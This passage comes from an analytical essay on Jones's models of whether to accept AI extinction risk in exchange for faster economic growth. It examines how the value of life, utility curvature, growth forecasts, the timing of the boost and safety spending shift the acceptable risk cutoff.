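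A rough forecast is enough for some decisions. When γ is 3, Jones's cutoff for the one-time gamble is 1.9%, and all four medians in Grace's survey are well above it. When γ is just above 1, all four are far below the cutoff. In either case, a forecast could be off by a factor of two without changing the advice. But when γ is 2, the cutoff and the usual survey median are nearly equal, and no survey of this kind is precise enough to show which is higher.

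## The value of life and the curvature of utility

An error in Jones's cutoff can reverse the advice as easily as an error in the forecast. The cutoff depends on v, the value of a year of life, and on γ, the curvature of utility. Economists have measured v reasonably well, though only for small risks. They disagree about γ, and the advice is much more sensitive to γ than to v.

### What wage studies measure

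The usual figure of about $10 million for a statistical life comes mainly from wage data. Employers generally have to pay more for dangerous work, so economists compare wages across jobs with different death rates, holding education, experience and other factors constant. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar one because it carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death. Together, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people also trade money for safety when they buy products. Some researchers instead use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death.

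The EPA's (2024) guidelines for its analysts recommend valuing a statistical life at $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. This is the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates, 21 of them from labour markets. The estimates range from $1.3 million to $30 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The studies were published between 1974 and 1991, and the agency acknowledges that they may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income".

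Newer work gives a similar number. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) collects 953 estimates from 68 labour-market studies and recommends $9.6 million for the United States. It prefers studies that use a complete census of workplace deaths, because errors in the death rates push estimates toward zero. It also corrects for publication bias, which arises because researchers and journals tend to drop results that are negative or look too low. The uncorrected mean of the whole sample is $12 million.

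By 2016, American agencies all valued a life at between $9.4 million and $9.7 million, but they draw on overlapping research, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. The World Bank, which used only surveys, started from $3.8 million for countries with an average income of about $37,000. If people there consume two-thirds of their income, as Americans do, v is 3.9 instead of 6, and the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 7.1%. Viscusi and Masterman distrust surveys because respondents don't have to pay the sums they name.

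### From a life to a year of life

Jones's papers imply two values of v. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones gets 6 from a life valued at $10 million and annual consumption of $40,000. In the companion paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the $10 million but uses annual consumption of $56,000. A remaining life is then worth 180 years of consumption, which makes v 4.5 when divided over 40 years. Jones does not calculate this second v because the companion paper uses only the value of the whole remaining life.

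This difference reverses one of his best-known results. With growth of 10% and a hazard of 2% a year, the planner should run the AI until v reaches 5. If v is already 6, the planner never starts. If v is 4.5, the planner with log utility runs the AI for five years, raises consumption by 65% and accepts a 9.5% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the run lasts only about ten months. At a hazard of 1%, lowering v from 6 to 4.5 lengthens the log-utility planner's run from 40 years to 55 and raises the accepted risk from 33% to 42%.

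This happens because the companion paper pairs recent consumption with an old round number for the value of life. Pairing that consumption with the US Department of Transportation's 2023 value of life brings v back to 5.9, but the 2023 value contains little new evidence about risk. The department calculates it by taking its 2012 value of $9.1 million and raising it each year for prices and real incomes, a method it adopted in 2013.

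Dividing by 40 is also questionable. The EPA advises its analysts against converting the value of a life into a value per year, because the conversion assumes that every year of life is worth the same. That assumption implies that older people would pay less for safety. Some studies find that they do, others find no clear pattern, and a few find that they pay more.

The conversion also requires a discount rate. If people care less about later years, this year must be worth more than one-fortieth of the total. At a discount rate of 3%, a $10 million life is worth $433,000 a year, and v is 7.7.

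| Value of a life | Consumption per person | Discount rate on later years | v | Highest yearly hazard at which the planner starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40,000 | None | 6 | 1.7% |
| $10 million | $56,000 | None | 4.5 | 2.2% |
| $13.2 million | $56,000 | None | 5.9 | 1.7% |
| $10 million | $56,000 | 3% | 7.7 | 1.3% |
| $5 million | $56,000 | None | 2.2 | 4.5% |
| $15 million | $56,000 | None | 6.7 | 1.5% |

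The last two rows use the ends of the range Jones tries in the companion paper. Across the table, the highest acceptable hazard varies by a factor of about three and a half, which is a lot for one input but much less than the spread of the risk forecasts.

### From one worker's risk to everyone's

Wage studies use data on people who face a risk of death of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundredth of a 1% risk. Jones calculates that valuing a life at $10 million implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, which most people do not have. Willingness to pay therefore cannot keep rising in proportion to risk, and in a growth-risk model the utility function determines where it stops doing so.

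The table below shows this for a person with v = 6 who faces a one-time risk of death and gets a permanent rise in consumption if they survive. Each entry is the smallest rise that makes the gamble worth taking.

| One-time risk | Straight line from small risks | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | No amount |
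| 20% | 120% | 350% | No amount | No amount |

The columns are nearly the same at a 1% risk and indistinguishable at the risks workers face. Wage studies can therefore establish v, but they provide almost no evidence about which column to use at a 10% risk.

The gamble in Jones's models also differs from wage risks because everyone faces it together. In an example from advice published by the EPA (2022), a one-in-a-million cut in everyone's yearly risk of death saves 310 lives in a population of 310 million. Removing a one-in-a-million chance that all 310 million die together also saves 310 lives on average, and Jones's planner would pay the same for either. Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. A planner who agreed would use lower cutoffs.

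Workers can also refuse a dangerous job, but nobody can opt out of an extinction risk. The EPA lists eight features that affect how people see a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic. It finds no consensus on how much, or even in which direction, these features change what people will pay to reduce a risk, so there is no accepted factor for adjusting v.

### Why the cutoff falls so fast

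The "no amount" entries arise because utility has an upper limit, which is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3, compared with welfare of 6 today. A person with γ = 2 would therefore reject any one-time gamble on permanent riches that gave them less than a 6/7 chance of survival, however large the prize.

Jones's cutoffs for faster growth, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3, are lower still, because people who refuse the gamble also get richer. Jones's 35% cutoff is for a γ of 1.01. Welfare still has an upper limit at that value, but the limit is almost 18 times today's welfare, so it hardly affects the planner's choice. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption on the first day, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be only 7.1%.

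Setting v to 4.5 raises the three cutoffs to 41%, 6.3% and 2.4%. The middle cutoff moves from just below the survey median of 5% to just above it, which changes the advice. Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 has a larger effect, raising the middle cutoff from 4.9% to 10.3%.

### What people's choices say about γ

Economists have tried to infer γ from several kinds of behaviour, including saving. Someone for whom extra consumption loses value quickly will want to spend evenly over a lifetime, so economists can learn about γ from how spending responds to interest rates and investment returns. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of this kind. They conclude that publication bias inflates the estimates, and that modellers choose even higher values for calibrations. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the corrected average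 at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, where high values help to explain why investors demand such large returns on shares.

Data on working hours suggest lower values of γ. If γ is high, the value of extra income falls quickly as income rises, so people should work less when their wages go up. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, shows that people do not cut back nearly enough for γ to exceed 2. Across 33 sets of estimates, the average γ is 0.71 and the highest is 1.78.

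People may spend more because they are working, which would hide some of the curvature. But people who lose their jobs cut their consumption by less than 10%, which limits the effect. Allowing for as much of it as the evidence permits raises the average only to 0.97. Chetty notes that insurance and investment choices imply far higher values. He takes the conflict as evidence that standard expected utility theory, which Jones's planner relies on, fails to explain how people handle risk.

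*New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) combines four methods, based on saving, insurance, spending patterns and the progressivity of income tax. Its central estimate of the elasticity is 1.5, and the confidence interval excludes 1.

Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, estimated γ by asking people questions such as whether $1,000 to a family with their income would make a bigger difference than $4,000 to a similar family with twice their income. Someone who thinks the two gifts would matter equally has a γ of 2. If the richer family would need $2,000 for the gifts to matter equally, γ is 1, and if it would need $8,000, γ is 3.

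Kimball and colleagues surveyed 278 Americans in 2005 and found that the median γ ranged from 0.6 for moving spending between years to 13.2 for parents' gifts to their adult children. Gambles over income and comparisons between families fell in between. The researchers therefore reject the idea that a single γ can describe all of these choices. The comparison between families is probably closest to Jones's model, whose planner must also judge how much less a dollar is worth to someone richer.

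Governments face the same question when they decide how much weight to give poor people's gains. In an article for Equitable Growth (2025), Daniel Acland recommends a weight of 5 for an income of $14,000 and 0.2 for an income of $140,000. A 25-fold difference in weight across a tenfold difference in income implies a γ of 1.4.

Feeding these values into Jones's formula, with v at 6 and his other assumptions unchanged, gives the following cutoffs:

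| Evidence | γ | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours, average (Chetty) | 0.71 | Any risk short of certainty |
| Working hours, highest average (Chetty) | 0.97 | 41% |
| Saving, economics (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 36% |
| Weights by income (Equitable Growth) | 1.4 | 12% |
| Four methods, UK (Groom and Maddison) | 1.5 | 10% |
| Saving, finance (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | 4.9% to 0.3% |

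The top row has no cutoff because, when γ is below 0.8, utility grows faster than the planner discounts it, so total welfare is infinite. That is a good reason not to use such a value here, even if it fits data on working hours well.

Most of the evidence from outside finance puts γ between about 1 and 1.5, which makes Jones's preferred value of 2 look high. Acland and Greenberg (2023) review the literature in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting* and still find considerable uncertainty. Hammitt (2026) is more pessimistic because every method needs strong assumptions, and suggests that anyone who weights people's gains by income must choose the weights by judgment.

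Nobody has data on people as rich as the ones in these models, which is a worse problem than disagreement. Acland caps his weights at $14,000 and $140,000, a range that covers about 85% of American households, because economists know little about the value of money outside it. At 10% annual growth, average consumption would rise from $56,000 to $140,000 in a little over nine years. The 55-fold rise in Jones's log-utility example would take it to about $3 million.

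So utility could be logarithmic over the whole range that economists have studied and then flatten out. The cutoff would be 9.7% if γ were 1 up to $140,000 and 2 above it, compared with 36% if γ were 1 throughout, and no study of present-day incomes could distinguish the two cases.

### Does γ fit the value of life?

The utility function also predicts how the value of a life-year changes as people get richer, and economists have data on that. In dollars, a life-year is worth u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u rises by 1/v percent and u′ falls by γ percent, so the dollar value of a life-year rises by about

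γ + 1/v percent

With v at 6, the income elasticity of the value of life is 1.2 when γ is 1, 2.2 when γ is 2 and 3.2 when γ is 3. Published estimates are mostly lower. Viscusi and Masterman find an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 in other countries.

If γ is 2, a life-year should be worth only 21% as much to an American with half the average consumption as to the average American. An elasticity of 0.6 makes it 66%. The formula does even worse at lower consumption. With γ at 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or $8,000 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead. But people that poor evidently value their lives, and Viscusi and Masterman put the value of a statistical life at $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries. Jones's planner only considers people richer than the average American,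 but it's hard to trust the formula for them when it fails so badly for poorer people.

Estimates from studies that follow one population over time are much higher. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, studied Taiwan from 1982 to 1997, when household earnings rose by 60% and the value of a statistical life rose fivefold. They also cite studies that followed the United States from 1940 to 1980 and the Chinese city of Chengdu from 2005 to 2016. Subtracting 1/v, with v = 6, from each elasticity gives the γ that fits it.

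| Evidence | Income elasticity | γ that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| US wage studies (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Wage studies elsewhere (Viscusi and Masterman) | Just above 1 | About 0.9 |
| US, 1940–1980 (cited by Hammitt and colleagues) | 1.5–2 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Chengdu, 2005–2016 (cited by Hammitt and colleagues) | 3 | 2.8 |
| Taiwan, simple comparison over time (Hammitt and colleagues) | 2–4.8 | 1.8–4.6 |
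| Taiwan, allowing for job choice (Hammitt and colleagues) | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |

AI would make a whole society richer over time, so the comparisons over time seem right, and they fit a γ of 2 fairly well. But Hammitt and colleagues argue that the simple comparison is biased, because the value workers appear to put on safety depends on the jobs they choose, and Taiwan's workers were moving into safer jobs. When the researchers predict each worker's choice of job and then compare workers with different household incomes, the elasticity falls below 1.

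An elasticity below 1 would undermine Jones's stopping rule. The planner switches the AI off because v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, keeps rising. With an elasticity of 0.6, the dollar value of a life-year still rises, but more slowly than consumption does, so v falls. A planner who found the AI worth starting would then have more reason to run it each year. Jones notes that v should never drop below 1, because a person would give up at least a year's consumption to be alive for that year, so the fall must eventually stop. Starting from 6, v would reach 1 once consumption had risen 88-fold.

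None of this proves that γ is below 1. In the simplest theory, the elasticity must exceed γ, but Hammitt and colleagues cite work showing that it need not exceed γ if people can change how many hours they work. An elasticity of 0.6 could therefore be consistent with a γ of 2, though not in Jones's utility function.

The elasticities are also too uncertain to identify γ precisely. The EPA has used values of 0.08, 0.4 and 1 to adjust for future income growth, and the lowest would require a negative γ, which would mean that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get richer. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to use one parameter for two purposes. In Jones's formula, once v is fixed, γ determines both how quickly extra consumption loses value and how quickly life gains value. A modeller who wanted both a γ of 2 and an elasticity below 1 would need a utility function that lets the two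 vary separately.

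## How large the growth boost is and when it arrives

The utility function values extra consumption, but the planner also needs to know how much AI would add, and when. Forecasts of growth with advanced AI range from about 2.5% a year to 30% or more, with Jones's 10% in between. Trend growth in American incomes stayed at 2% a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, so anyone who expects much faster growth has to explain why AI would be different.

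### How growth could reach 30% a year

One explanation starts from long-run economic history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, which it calls explosive growth. Growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more computers, and if those computers can do research, extra output would again produce extra ideas.

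*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar figure without assuming a burst of ideas. As long as production needs human thinking, the supply of people limits it, and people, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. Once machines can do every essential task, the economy can grow about as fast as it adds computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put that rate at 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computer chips (Moore's law). They assume that energy, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturization won't get in the way. They also assume that the pace will hold when hardware drives the whole economy, though chipmakers achieved it when computing was a small part of the economy. The figure applies only after full automation, so it can't be used to predict when the boost begins.

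Epoch AI, a research group, gets fast growth well before that point. In its GATE model, investment in computing and research lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports 12% growth in world output when AI does 40% of tasks, even with three complications included to slow growth. One of these assumes that workers who lose tasks to AI never move to other tasks. A few East Asian economies grew that fast at their peak, but they were catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

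People in the industry often give numbers like these, and OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects annual growth of about 10–15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Trammell's co-author on the paper about state and transition hazards, has suggested that annual growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Doubling every year would mean 100% annual growth, but doubling twice in a decade would require only about 15%.

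### Why the last tasks could hold growth back

Jones himself now expects the gains to take much longer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model in which every product needs many tasks and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In its simplest form, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Suppose σ is below 1 and machines make the output of every task infinite except one. Total output then equals the output of that one task. Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s had access to, without being 100 million times more productive. A computer can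 invert a matrix at lightning speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks since 1950. Machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American private business, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. The authors get the pace of automation by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half that pace, the gap in private business would be at least 0.1 points instead of 3.6.

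They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than steady 2% growth would have made them. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it fits the present badly.

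The estimates are also still changing. Growth in 2040 in the computer-industry case is 9.6% in the March 2026 draft and 13% in Jones's slides from 1 May. Some critics think even 13% is far too low. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to the weight economists give to weak links.

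Despite their different numbers, the two camps agree that growth explodes once machines can do every task, and the reason is much the same in Jones and Tonetti's model as in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They disagree about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. Past growth can't resolve this disagreement, and neither will growth in the near future. In the private-business simulation, the paths with and without eventual full automation are indistinguishable for 75 years.

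### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, people who work on AI in industry or policy, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in all three expert groups was that American GDP would grow 2.5% a year over the five years to 2030. The experts cited the long record of steady growth, slow adoption, an ageing population, regulation and shortages of infrastructure.

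The survey's respondents also forecast growth in a rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist forecast 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 5.3%. The economists' typical range ran from 1% to 7%, and the AI experts' from 2.3% to 9.3%. Because the scenario already includes rapid progress, forecasters' past underestimates of AI progress are no reason to raise these figures. The figures still call for caution because only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

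The experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. A modeller therefore cannot get the growth input from a forecast of AI capabilities alone.

The economists Moll and Imas take a position between the survey and the industry. In a September 2026 article, which OODA Loop summarises, they consider double-digit growth in rich countries extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and defend 4–5%. The lowest estimate, which Karger and colleagues cite, is a 2024 one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He adds up the savings on tasks that AI could profitably take over in the near term and gets 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

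### A jump in income or faster growth

Some of these forecasts describe a lasting change in the growth rate, and others describe a one-time rise in the level of income, after which growth returns to normal. The planner values the two very differently.

Jones and Tonetti have a simple formula for the one-off kind. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

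(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work is about a third of GDP, and infinite productivity in all of it would raise GDP by 19% if σ is 0.3 (the draft rounds this down to 18%). Jones repeats the 19% figure in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor.

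The choice of σ is also a judgment. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anthropic Institute, 2026) and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The next table applies the formula to all cognitive work and puts the result into Jones's build-or-leave gamble, assuming that the whole rise comes at once and that growth then continues at 2%.

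| σ | One-off rise in income | Risk cutoff, γ = 1 | Risk cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 19% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 50% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 240% | 15% | 5.1% |
| 1 | Infinite | Any risk short of certainty | 7.1% |

At γ = 2, the same technical achievement can justify an extinction risk of 1.2% or 5.1%, depending on a parameter that Jones's growth-risk models don't include.

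Korinek and colleagues also show how easy it is to confuse a one-time jump in GDP with a lasting rise in its growth rate. In their model, AI does a growing share of cognitive work, while physical work is unchanged. They run three scenarios, without assigning probabilities, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, GDP is growing 15% a year by 2030. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes this as doubling the economy every four and a half years, but the model stops in 2030, before the first such doubling. Faster research, the most likely source of lasting growth, adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three scenarios, though the researchers think the true effect is probably larger.

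If only the 32% lasts, the cutoff is 1.8% when γ is 2 and 3.8% under log utility. If the 15% growth continues forever, the cutoffs are 5.6% and 48%. Permanent growth therefore raises the cutoff threefold when γ is 2 and almost thirteenfold under log utility. The increase is larger under log utility because utility curves less, so a planner still cares a great deal about the enormous incomes that growth eventually brings. In Jones's formula, permanent growth of 10% is worth as much as a one-time tripling of consumption today if γ is 2, and as much as a 55-fold rise under log utility.

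Jones's planner counts average consumption per person, so neither GDP nor world output is quite the right input. Total output can rise just because the population grows, and an economy that is rapidly building data centres and robots may invest much of its extra income instead of consuming it. The average also doesn't show who gets the money. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

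### How much the size of the boost matters

Suppose every forecast referred to consumption per person and to permanent growth that starts today. Both assumptions are generous. Jones's formula, with v at 6 and the other inputs unchanged, then gives these cutoffs:

| Growth with AI | Who gives a figure like it | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median expert (Karger and colleagues) | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
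| 3.5% | Median economist, rapid AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | 9.7% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 5% | Moll and Imas, top of range | 18% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 10% | Jones | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 15% | Amodei, top of range | 48% | 12% | 5.6% |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 67% | 14% | 6.3% |
| Infinite | Jones's "singularity" | Any risk short of certainty | 17% | 7.1% |

In the last column, whether growth is 10% or 30% makes little difference. Of the 25 units of welfare that ordinary growth does not achieve, growth of 5% adds 10.7, 10% adds 16.7 and 30% adds 21.9. Even if the industry's optimists are right about growth, Jones's cutoff rises by less than 1.5 percentage points.

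The lower forecasts matter more. Moving from 10% growth to the economists' 3.5% cuts the γ = 2 cutoff by more than half, to 2.1%, well below the usual survey median of 5% for catastrophe. Under log utility, the size of the boost matters at every level because welfare rises linearly with the growth rate. Halving growth from 10% to 5% halves the cutoff.

In Jones's first model, the highest yearly hazard at which the planner starts the AI rises in proportion to growth. This limit, g/v, is 0.8% for 5% growth, 1.7% for 10% and 5% for 30%, whatever the value of γ. It keeps rising because the planner is only deciding whether to take one more small step, and the ceiling on utility does not yet affect that choice. The curvature of utility matters later, when the planner decides where to stop.

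### Danger now, growth later

The table assumes that growth speeds up on the day the planner takes the risk. Jones has since argued, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Large gains require machines to take over the great majority of tasks, while an attacker only has to break one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth, but it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab.

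To see how such a gap affects the cutoff, suppose the planner takes the whole risk today but growth stays at 2% for some years before rising to 10%.

| Years until the boost | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 32% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 28% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 20% | 3.3% | 1.0% |

A delay of τ years multiplies the welfare gain by e^(−(r+(γ−1)g₀)τ), where r is the effective discount rate and g₀ is growth without AI. With γ at 2 and both rates at 2%, the gain shrinks by about 4% for each year of delay. Half of that comes from discounting and half from ordinary growth, which makes people richer in the meantime, so the boost adds less to their welfare.

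For a planner with γ = 2, a 20-year wait therefore lowers the acceptable risk more than halving the growth rate does. Even infinite consumption 20 years from now justifies a risk of only 3.3%, about the same as 5% growth starting today. Twenty years is not a pessimistic guess, since Jones notes in the May slides that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the first successful trials.

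Much of the drop in the cutoff comes from the delay between the danger and the boost. If the planner could put off the gamble for 20 years, so that the danger and the boost arrived together, the cutoff at that point would be 3.2% instead of 2.3%. It would still be below today's 4.9%, because people would be about 50% richer by then and would have less to gain.

### Large gains and large dangers in the same worlds

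So far, growth has varied while the risk was held fixed, as if the two were independent. Jones warns in *The A.I. Dilemma* that they are correlated. AI seems most likely to kill everyone in the same worlds where it raises living standards enormously, since both require very powerful AI.

An invented example shows the problem with ignoring this. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI is an ordinary technology that raises growth to 3% and carries a 0.1% risk of extinction. In the other, it raises growth to 20% and carries a 10% risk. The average risk is about 5%. If γ is 2, the cutoffs are 1.5% in the first world and 5.9% in the second.

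| World | Cutoff | Advice using the average risk of 5% | Advice using the world's own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% growth | 1.5% | Don't build | Build (risk 0.1%) |
| 20% growth | 5.9% | Build | Don't build (risk 10%) |

A planner who uses the average risk makes the wrong choice in both worlds. But under log utility the cutoffs are 6.7% and 56%, and the planner builds in every case, so the correlation changes the choice only when the cutoffs are close to the risks.

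One safeguard is to take the growth and risk estimates from the same person. Amodei, who expects growth of 10–15%, also gave the 10–25% estimate of catastrophe quoted earlier. If catastrophe meant extinction, a planner with log utility would accept even a 25% risk in return for 10% growth, but a planner with γ = 2 would refuse even a 10% risk in return for 15% growth. The cutoff for the second planner is 5.6%.

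Another approach is to take the growth and the risk from the same scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, which supports the idea that danger grows with capability. By the rough conversion used earlier, the chance of extinction in the rapid scenario is about 2.5%. Karger and colleagues asked about growth in a very similar rapid scenario. At γ = 2, the AI experts' 5.3% growth gives a cutoff of 3.4%, which is above the 2.5% risk, so the planner builds. The economists' 3.5% growth gives a cutoff of 2.1%, which is too low for the planner to build. Both comparisons are crude, because the growth and the risk would each build up over decades.

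The same survey suggests that the correlation between growth and danger is weaker than Jones's remark implies. The economists forecast growth of only 3.5% even with machines that surpass people at most tasks. If they are right, AI can be powerful enough to be dangerous without making anyone much richer for a long time. Similarly, a modeller who accepts the weak-link argument has good reason to lower the growth input but not the risk.

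## How much risk safety spending removes

So far the planner has had no way to make AI safer. In practice people can spend money on safety, and how much they should spend depends on how much risk the money removes, which nobody has measured. Jones's companion paper on safety spending is the fullest attempt to work out how much to spend without that measurement.

### The spending rule

The model has one gamble, which comes at the end of a period of T years. In the baseline T is 10. During those years people spend a share s of GDP on safety and consume the rest. The chance of extinction at the end is

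δ(s) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−as)], with a = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones says in slides from August 2025. Spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount could cut it below 0.5%.

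Each extra dollar of safety costs the utility of the consumption people give up, u′(c). In return the risk falls slightly, and the benefit is that fall, −δ′(s), multiplied by the welfare people would lose if they died. The planner spends until the two are equal. With the risk function above and γ as the curvature of utility, this gives

e^(as) = a × φ × δ₀ × V × (1 − s)^γ

where V is the value of the rest of a person's life, in years of consumption. As people spend more, the left side rises, because they remove the cheapest risk first. The right side falls, because poorer people miss each dollar more.

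A remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption today. An average American has 40 years left, and ten of them will have passed when the gamble comes, so the value falls to 135 years of consumption. Discounting at 1% a year reduces V to 122. With γ at 2, the two sides are equal when s is 15.8%, or about $4.9 trillion a year for the United States. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

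Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending (δ₀) is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Removable share (φ) is 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Removable share is 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 0.2 of that share (ξ) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
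| A year's GDP removes 0.8 of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The gamble comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The gamble comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

As safety work becomes more effective, the best share of GDP to spend on it rises and then falls. The share more than doubles when ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but it is lower again at 0.8 because a smaller sum then achieves most of the risk reduction. Solving the rule for other values gives 1.7% of GDP when ξ is 0.16 and nothing when it is 0.15. The baseline ξ of 0.5 is almost exactly where the best share peaks.

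Jones writes the condition for spending nothing as

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all the removable risk. It equals φ × δ₀ × V, or about 0.6 of a year's GDP, which makes the left side 3 in the baseline. Dividing either φ or ξ by five would bring the left side below 1, and so would a δ₀ of 0.1%. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety if the danger is very small or if spending does little to reduce it. This happens in about a third of Jones's random draws of the inputs.

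### Why the same paper also gives 1.8%

Jones's rough calculation, described earlier, multiplies three numbers to get 1.8%, while the full model gives almost nine times as much. Both come from the condition that the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the elasticity of risk (its responsiveness to spending) times the risk times the value of life. Writing the full model's solution in this form shows where the two calculations differ.

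| Factor | Rough calculation | Full model at its optimum | Full model as a multiple of rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of risk | 0.01 | 0.275 | 27.5 |
| Extinction risk | 1% | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| Value of a remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 103 | 0.57 |
| Ratio of spending to consumption | 1.8% | 18.8% | 10.4 |

The elasticity more than accounts for the gap. The other two factors lower the full model's answer, because people spending 15.8% of GDP have already removed a third of the risk and have less to live on.

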